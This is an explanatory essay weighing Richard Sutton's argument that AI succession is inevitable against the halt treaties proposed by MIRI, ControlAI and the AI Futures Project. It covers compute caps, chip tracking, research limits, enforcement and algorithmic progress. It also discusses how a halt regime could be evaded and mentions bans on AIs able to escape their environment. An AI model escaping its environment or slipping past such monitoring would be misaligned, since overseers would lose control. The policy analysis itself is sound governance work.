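# Could a coordinated global halt override AI succession? The proposals of MIRI, ControlAI and others, and Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable

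## Why does Richard Sutton think AI succession cannot be stopped?

AI succession is the transfer of most power and resources from present-day humans to artificial intelligence, or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. Some researchers think no agreement among governments could prevent this. Several organisations disagree and have drafted agreements meant to stop it.

Richard Sutton, a professor of computer science at the University of Alberta, is among the most prominent scientists who call succession inevitable. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own AI lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

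The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents MIRI's idea of a treaty enforced by an international body. ControlAI, a campaign group, lobbies for a similar ban. Either plan would impose a halt, meaning an internationally agreed and enforced stop to work that leads towards ASI, lasting until the parties meet stated conditions or a stated period ends.

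A halt requires something measurable, and the usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations developers use to train an AI model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplications. Totals can reach figures like 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip running at full speed would need about 30 years to reach that total, and a thousand would need about 12 days. The plans for a halt rely heavily on the fact that chips in such numbers are easier to find than ideas.

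### The four-part argument

Sutton set out his reasoning in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. As Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, recorded it, the argument runs:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
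4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said these four tenets together make succession to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans" more or less inevitable. Patel agreed with all four. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the same tenets, in different words, from a speech Sutton gave in Shanghai that month.

Sutton's argument is missing a premise. He observes that nobody speaks for humanity now and concludes that succession is inevitable. That follows only if no body or agreement able to stop ASI will ever exist, and he gave Patel no argument for that claim.

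He also sets the bar for agreement higher than a ban requires. Governments that disagree about nearly everything can still agree to forbid one thing. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an opinion piece, cites the nuclear treaty that the Cold War rivals reached in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of missiles without sharing a view of how to run the world. Someone defending Sutton could reply that ASI is a special case because whoever controlled it might end up running the world, so governments can't agree to ban it without also agreeing on how the world should be run. That is a serious reply, but it is a prediction about what governments will want, so it needs evidence about governments.

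Sutton says only that succession will happen "eventually", so a halt of fifty or even five hundred years would not contradict him. He also counts augmented humans as successors, so a world that banned ASI forever but spent centuries enhancing human brains would still have undergone succession by his definition. Only a permanent halt that also covered augmentation could prove him wrong. A government can therefore learn very little from his conclusion about the next thirty years.

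A global halt would remove Sutton's premise that the world lacks agreement, at least on this one matter, and would suspend his two premises about research for as long as it lasted. It would not affect his premise that the most intelligent things gain power, and MIRI accepts something close to it. MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Sutton and MIRI both expect that a vastly more intelligent system would end up in charge, but they disagree about whether people can decline to build one and whether its arrival would be a triumph or a catastrophe.

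Sutton's scientific views arguably pose a bigger problem for a halt than his political ones. He considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a dead end, and expects progress from agents that keep learning from their own experience. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he imagined a core architecture of "something like five pages of code", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Constantin reports that Sutton's new laboratory aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Such systems would need few chips, so inspectors who count chips would have little to find. Sutton also told Chinese reporters that nobody can keep a technical secret in the long run, as 金 (2026) recorded in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*.

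But he hasn't built it, and he told the MIT audience that he could not show large-scale examples because the field still lacks reliable continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing what came before. His forecasts are also cautious. In March 2025 he put the chance of human-like AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 (BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*). In July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence deeply by 2030, and 50% by 2040 (金, 2026, *"经验时代"的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*). On those odds, there is a 50% chance that governments have until 2040 or later before that understanding arrives.

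### Control, cooperation and consent

Sutton would not want humanity to coordinate on a halt even if it could. At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, he listed calls to pause AI, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of "centralized control" driven by fear. He likened them to speech restrictions and tariffs, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*. His alternative is decentralised cooperation, in which many parties with different goals work together without anyone in charge. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports the reasons he gave in a lecture in Singapore. He argued that central authorities may take too much power and abuse it, or create too much friction, and that they interfere with cooperation, which he called the source of everything good in the world.

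That September, a reporter asked him about a United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence. He strongly opposed the idea, saying that someone would have to be in control and it might be Donald Trump. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) adds that he likens a good society to a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates. So he treats the absence of a world authority as a fact in his argument to Patel, but he would also like to preserve it.

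In the abstract of a February talk at UCLA, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and presents AI as the universe's inevitable next step. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people who fear AI have reasons to exaggerate its importance and its speed, according to iFeng's *图灵奖得主重磅发言：AI还"比较弱小且不可靠"* (2026). Both statements are general, and neither mentions a treaty. His Edmonton remark about pauses seems to be the closest he has come to judging plans like MIRI's.

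If succession is inevitable, it is odd for Sutton to urge people to resist calls for control, since the controls would fail anyway. The best answer he could give is that they would do a lot of damage before they failed. That position is coherent, but it makes the dispute about the harm a halt would do, and a long enough delay could justify that harm.

Towards the end of the interview, Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called the point very important. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because if it will happen whatever people decide, it will be imposed on those who do not want it. Perhaps he means that each step will be voluntary, such as when a firm hires an AI manager or a patient accepts an implant. But the firm's competitors must then follow or close, and these free choices may together produce a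 world that most people would have refused. The principle does not clearly favour either side of the debate over a halt, because either outcome would be imposed on people who object, whether they are researchers who want to continue or people who want them to stop.

Sutton has at times sounded less certain. At a 2023 panel in Toronto, he argued that people should not resist the rise of AI. But one point of agreement that Rifat took from the discussion, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, was that history has unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter. That fits badly with the claim that succession is inevitable.

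### The historical case for inevitability

Sutton gave Patel no historical evidence that bans on technology fail, but *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) provides some. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They write about automating all jobs rather than about ASI, but the same reasoning applies. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

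Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that Spain and the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. They infer that inventions arrive soon after their prerequisites do, whoever the inventor is.

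Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can easily restrain a technology that has good substitutes. The near-end of nuclear power in the United States therefore proves little about whether a ban on AI would work, because coal and gas could replace it. They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them. They also cite the attempt by Catholic monarchies to censor the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

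They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits and has been feasible for only about one generation, so nobody has lost much by abstaining. They conclude that governments may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but will not forgo it.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. A company that recruits people to automate all work benefits if those people believe someone will automate it anyway. This incentive is a reason to check the essay's examples carefully, but not to reject them.

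In *Technocalvinism*, Drago went through the essay by Barnett and colleagues section by section. (Drago has a commercial interest too, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual people economically useful.) Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, and that Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, but nothing as complex appeared again until the fourteenth century AD at the earliest. Drago also gives examples of deliberate steering. Governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the Apollo programme reached the Moon long before any market would have paid for the trip. Drago's sharpest charge is that Barnett and colleagues have made their thesis impossible to refute, since they can class any technology people didn't adopt as one that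 offered no decisive advantage.

That charge is only partly fair. Anyone can ask in advance whether a technology promises a fast and large advantage, and nearly everyone in this dispute would say that advanced AI does. Drago's own examples also have a weakness. The Aztecs neglected the cart without anyone forbidding it, and no rival in the region used carts either. In the cases of solar power and Apollo, governments sped up a technology, whereas a halt has to hold one back.

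Each of the failed bans left out rivals who had every reason to continue. Britain and Washington each acted alone, and Catholic monarchs could censor their own printers but not the presses of Protestant cities. A halt of the kind MIRI and ControlAI want would be an agreement among the rivals themselves, so these episodes are mainly evidence against a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops without the others. Similarly, stopping Bell would not have stopped the telephone, because Gray was also working on it, but nobody was trying to stop both. Encryption is software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing. The same is true of a finished AI model, but training a new frontier model is expensive, unless Sutton's five pages of code are found.

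Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the record is mixed. Nine states have them. Almost every other country has renounced them by treaty, the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But all of that restraint came after the bomb was invented, and a halt on ASI would have to come before anyone builds it. The precedents in the Transformer piece have the same flaw, because governments already had the missiles and the poison gas, knew what they did, and had other weapons to use instead. The United States also withdrew from the missile treaty in 2019.

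In the remaining case, cloning, restraint did come first, through national laws and scientific disapproval, without a binding global treaty. Barnett and colleagues are right that we can learn little from it about restraint under competitive pressure. But they dismiss a generation of abstention as short, when a generation without ASI would be a large success for people who want delay. A halt requires rivals to give up something that nobody has built yet and that they all expect to bring quick and decisive power. No case in either list matches this. There have been few attempts at it, so history is weak evidence for either side.

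Humanity's ability to act together can also change. Routine international inspection of weapons plants barely existed before 1945. It is fair to doubt that this ability can grow within decades, and AI may not allow centuries, but Sutton and Barnett both argue as though it could not grow at all. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace confident forecasts about AI to beliefs about how history works rather than to technical knowledge. They add that believing a transformation is coming creates pressure to reach it first. A government that thinks the race is unstoppable has little reason to sign an agreement to halt, and its refusal then counts as evidence that the race is unstoppable.

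### Three meanings of "override"

Whether a halt could override succession depends on what counts as overriding it. The most demanding aim is to prevent succession permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Sutton and the Mechanize writers hold that a permanent ban is impossible. However long a ban lasted, it could not quite refute them, because it could still fail later.

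Neither Sutton's claim that succession will "eventually" happen nor the Mechanize essay rules out delaying it, which is a smaller aim than stopping it. Keller largely shares the view that technology shapes societies, but *Water Above the Ocean* answers the metaphor of the stream by pointing out that although water runs downhill, some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years.

People could also use a halt to choose the terms of succession, meaning how fast it comes, who or what takes over, and what humans keep. Sutton acknowledged in the interview that the outcomes could be good or bad, so even on his view people have something to decide. Keller compares succession to the end of the British Empire, which was bound to come. Canada and Australia took over power from London slowly and peacefully, but in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds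 of thousands.

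## What would the proposed halts forbid, and how would they be checked?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the fullest treaty text. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, stop AI from advancing towards ASI, and inspect each other to check compliance. Its forerunner, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) covers the draft's fifteen articles and leaves its main limits unchanged.

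An Executive Council would run the agreement and decide unanimously, with the United States and China as its only members at first. An inspectorate under the Council, called the Coalition Technical Body, could adjust thresholds and definitions unless a Council member vetoed the change. In an emergency, the inspectorate's director-general could change key thresholds alone, but the change would need the Council's approval after thirty days.

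### The limits on training

The draft would ban anyone in a member country from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and observation, and smaller runs would require neither. MIRI's summary also lists a cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot or an agent. This cap is presumably meant to prevent developers from taking a large existing model and continuing to improve it.

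AI companies already train models well above these limits. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ban's threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the threshold. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using all of these models, because the draft restricts training but not inference, the running of finished models.

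The cap is looser than the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 suggests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate a fourfold gap closes in about fifteen months, so by now a developer could probably train a model as good as R1 without exceeding the cap. They expect this, and say that models trained at the cap when an agreement starts may be much more capable than models trained with the same compute in 2025. They still chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a cap set too high could be disastrous.

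Whether a halt can safely leave inference unrestricted also depends on when it begins. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's regime, permits inference on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If a finished model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, a ban on new training would come too late. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then also have to control how people run models, and that this would be more invasive.

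### Finding and watching the chips

Nobody can enforce a limit on operations without knowing where the chips are, so the draft would require members to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of the computing power of one H100, so the rule would not affect households.

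The 16-chip rule protects the upper threshold fairly well but the lower one hardly at all. At about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, the largest legal size, would perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It could reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval, in about a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the outright ban, would take about two years of running without a break.

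This protection fails if people can link small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, training one model over the internet at full efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a week. Today's methods lose a lot of time when chips are far apart, and the draft would forbid research that might reduce that loss.

Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. Inspectors would monitor the factories, and any that refused would have to close.

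Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would first have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could limit how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs need much faster links than running a model does. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually handle much of this monitoring, but until then inspectors would need continuing physical access. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing.

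A developer who wanted to train a model between the two thresholds would hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve. The Technical Body could examine the model partway through training and pause the run if it found something alarming. MIRI borrows much of this from arms control. The START I treaty required the two sides to share data from missile tests, for example, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps cameras in nuclear plants.

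### The limits on research

The draft restricts research as well as computing, because better methods would let people build the same AI with fewer chips. The restrictions cover work on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The Technical Body would put some of this work under review and ban the rest. Researchers could still build narrow systems, such as ones for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

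Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think these ones are unavoidable. They believe checking compliance is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that each permitted training run used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

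That last check works only on people who apply for permission. To find anyone else, inspectors depend on somebody talking, and a small group that believes in its work may keep quiet for years. The draft is also written for today's methods, though members may later extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not hold if an approach that needs far less computing succeeded, and Sutton is working on that kind of approach.

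### Punishing violations

Inspections can expose a secret project but cannot stop a government that breaks the rules openly. Members would begin by denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a state or company tried to build ASI anyway, members could restrict its trade and assets, bar its people from travelling and appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII recognises a right to attack the facilities involved as a last resort, by hacking or military force. According to MIRI, the attackers would have to try other means first, except in an emergency. They would also have to limit the harm to others, explain themselves publicly and stop once the project stopped. The Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

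These rules would work better against a small rogue state than against either founder, the United States or China. The Council acts only by consensus, so either founder could presumably block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies, whom the draft expects both countries to use, and on the right of individual members to act under Article XII. But an American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers even if the treaty allowed it. Between the founders, the most important penalty is probably the end of the agreement, after which each would expect the other to race.

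### ControlAI's bans on dangerous abilities

ControlAI's plan would forbid certain kinds of AI as well as regulating quantities of computing. *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI's Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in October 2024, aims to prevent ASI for at least 20 years. In its first stage, Phase 0, countries would pass laws immediately against three kinds of system:

- AIs that improve other AIs
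- AIs able to escape the environment in which they run
- "unbounded" AIs, whose capabilities nobody can reliably predict or limit in advance

*A Narrow Path* would also require licences for large amounts of compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls the result defence in depth, in which developers must also make the case that their systems are safe.

The ban on AIs that improve AIs is probably the most demanding of these. When a reader called it too onerous, ControlAI replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning AIs that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, and not ordinary human-written software. Another reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AIs are found systems in this sense. The exemption therefore helps companies that make ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, but not AI companies, whose engineers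 now use language models to write much of their code.

In a separate brief for lawmakers, ControlAI proposes requiring a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP and a compute licence for any data centre or cloud provider above 10^17 FLOP per second, the output of roughly a hundred H100s. Developers who build applications on licensed models would need a licence too. Applicants for a training licence would have to present plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. Data centres would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. In ControlAI's brief for the United States, the regulator would also set safety standards covering a system from design to monitoring after release.

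The training threshold in this brief is ten times MIRI's, and a run above it would need a licence, whereas MIRI would forbid the run outright. A company could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 without a licence. The two schemes are more alike on hardware. A data centre just under ControlAI's limit would need about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI's 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24. In both schemes, a cluster small enough to go unsupervised is too slow to matter much, unless its owner combines it with others.

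A compute limit is also easier to enforce than a ban on an ability. An inspector can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but someone has to train and test a model to learn whether it can break out of its environment, and by then the dangerous system may exist. ControlAI tries to avoid this problem by demanding that developers justify safety in advance, but doing so relies on a science of predicting capabilities that ControlAI itself considers immature.

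Phase 0 consists of national laws, so a country that moved early would face the disadvantages of pausing alone until others followed. Phase 1 is meant to fix that by creating international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. One of them is GUARD, a joint international project for advanced AI research that would replace competing national efforts. In Phase 2, researchers would develop ways to measure intelligence and to design safe systems from the start, and use them to build what ControlAI calls transformative AI under human control.

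### Slowing down with the laboratories open

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a different plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story about what governments should do, and its proposal is called Plan A. The United States and China make a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when the group would otherwise have expected it. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the group's view as that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down.

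Plan A contains two halts inside a longer slowdown. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, governments first declare their computing resources and pause all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop again when AI matches the best human experts, and use many of these AIs to study how to make superintelligence safe.

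The inspections resemble MIRI's. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) has the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move those into data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed a plan whose first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars and which would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

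The inspectors would enforce very different limits. Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow up to fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives an American cap for 2032 equivalent to 5 billion H100s. Together, the chips allowed under that cap could perform 10^24 operations, the level of MIRI's ban, in a fifth of a second.

Plan A would also make AI companies publish their research methods, whereas MIRI would stop people from developing certain methods at all. The companies would keep secret only the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If every company could copy a new method, none would gain much by racing to find one, and outsiders could spot dangerous work early. The drawback is that a secret project could copy the published methods too. The AI Futures Project accepts this, arguing that algorithms are hard to contain anyway and that a project with few chips would still fall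 behind.

Plan A would discourage China and the United States from breaking the deal by placing each country's new data centres within reach of the other's forces. In its scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country is expected to destroy its own chips before the other can seize them. Plan A calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

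*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, the ability that Sutton told his MIT audience was missing. American regulators want to ban the work, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until China agrees to a ban that binds both sides. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current race.

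This criticism also applies in part to MIRI's Executive Council, because its two governments must agree unanimously and so will also have to bargain. But if they deadlocked, research of this kind would probably stay illegal under MIRI's draft until both agreed to allow it, whereas under Plan A a company could continue until both agreed to stop it.

The same critique raises a privacy concern. Governments could tap the data flowing through most AI chips, in a scenario where nearly all business and politics runs on AI. The plan reserves only a small share of chips for services that keep no records of what users ask. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work if that share were much larger.

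### How each halt would end

MIRI's draft sets no end date for the restrictions, which might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift them once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend. They would also want broad agreement that the methods would work on ASI, firm controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build it cautiously. Leaders could add other conditions, such as an answer to mass unemployment.

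This can fairly be criticized as not being an exit plan, because the conditions are vague, Scher and colleagues leave the details open, and governments would have no test for whether alignment research had succeeded. However, the Council could amend the agreement by consensus, and members would hold a review conference every three years.

That reply shows that the halt could end, but it does little to ensure that it would end at the right time. Either founder could block a relaxation, and either could leave on 12 months' notice. If the United States believed that ASI had become safe to build and China did not, the United States could lawfully proceed only by withdrawing. During the notice period, the Technical Body would try to ensure that the departing country could not pursue ASI. The country would have a duty to cooperate, but if it was leaving to build ASI, it would have a strong incentive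 not to.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a halt of at least 20 years, and what follows depends on the science researchers develop by then. Transformative AI under human control need not be superintelligent, so the plan leaves open whether anyone would ever build ASI. Plan A names a year only as part of its story. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause at expert level could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

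None of the three plans would permanently forbid superhuman AI, unlike the ban that Senator Sanders has proposed. MIRI's title refers to the "premature" creation of ASI, and the treaty draft that preceded it would prevent ASI "under present conditions". Under Plan A, governments would hand AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons in about 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership would remain in charge of ordinary policy. Superintelligence would come after that handover, so Plan A's halt would prepare for a form of AI succession.

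## Could a halt last for decades once it was signed?

A cap on training compute works only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the cap allows. Researchers keep lowering that amount by finding better methods and data, which is called algorithmic progress. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that requires 10^27 FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap of 10^24 in about 6.3 years.

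Over 20 years, threefold annual gains multiply to a factor of about 3.5 billion. The 10^27 FLOP would shrink to about 3 × 10^17, which a single H100 could perform in five minutes. This extrapolation is not a forecast, but it shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to one within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

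### How fast methods are improving

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 estimate for 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training. For each level of performance on a set of ten benchmarks, MIRI tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it. That requirement fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

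The results ranged from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter attributed this to two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. MIRI removed them, but the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter still suspected that developers had tuned later models to the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

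Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include a sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The post's author, Anson Ho, gives a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Some recent estimates stay near the old figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the falling price of running models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, also implies about threefold.

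| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for 10^27 FLOP to fall to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's personal best guess | 3.0 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall guess | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 1.7 years |

MIRI's figures measure how quickly developers can match an existing model's capabilities with less compute. This is easier than developing new capabilities, partly because a strong model can generate training data for a weaker one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The faster rates therefore apply best to abilities that today's models already have. The compute needed for ASI may fall more slowly, because there is no existing superintelligence to copy.

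A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. If most progress works like this, developers who cannot train larger models will gain little from it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing.

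This is encouraging for supporters of a halt, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is a very long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also warns that a lasting shortage of compute might lead people to develop methods suited to small runs. Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies short of chips had already turned to more efficient algorithms and engineering. A cap would probably slow progress without stopping it.

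To protect a thousandfold margin, governments would have to hold yearly gains to about twofold for a ten-year halt, or about 1.4-fold for a twenty-year halt. Both limits assume that the dangerous capability requires 10^27 FLOP when the halt begins, and nobody knows whether it does. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls its thresholds a gamble. MIRI is betting that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train ASI with the methods known at signing, and that 10^22 will not be enough with any methods people discover illegally afterwards.

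### Why research is harder to police than chips

Chips are bulky and countable, and one company makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. But anyone can copy an algorithm, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Useful experiments can also require very little compute. The largest ones in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* would each take one H100 about 17 minutes. They used a ten-thousandth of the compute at which MIRI's draft would start to require approval.

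Small experiments can mislead, however. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A secret group could come up with promising ideas but would struggle to find out which ones worked at large scale.

MIRI answers that few people have the necessary skills, and *The Closing Window* adds that a government would find it hard to recruit leading researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. This is a good argument about the first few years of a halt. Over decades, though, new students can learn from everything already in print, and some researchers may move to countries that refuse inspections. Governments may also keep inspectors out of classified research programmes, even innocent ones. And if AI systems can do the research, interviewing human experts will reveal much less.

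Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If someone made a discovery of that size in secret, inspectors might have no warning.

### More chips, and models that do research

The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months (October 2026), and total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year (November 2026). If the stock has kept growing at that rate since January, it now equals roughly 35 million H100s.

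The danger depends on how many chips inspectors miss, so finding the same share of a larger stock gives less protection. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of chips. Even then, the missing 1.5% would have been equivalent to 225,000 H100s in January and would be equivalent to about 525,000 now. If one group controlled all the chips missing now and could link them efficiently, it could perform 10^27 operations in about three weeks. This is a worst case, because the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and half a million H100s in one place would draw hundreds of megawatts.

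Most chips are easy to locate. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But chips are getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. After 20 years at that rate, the power of 16 H100s would cost about $2,600 instead of $500,000. A long halt would therefore also need MIRI's restrictions on chip research.

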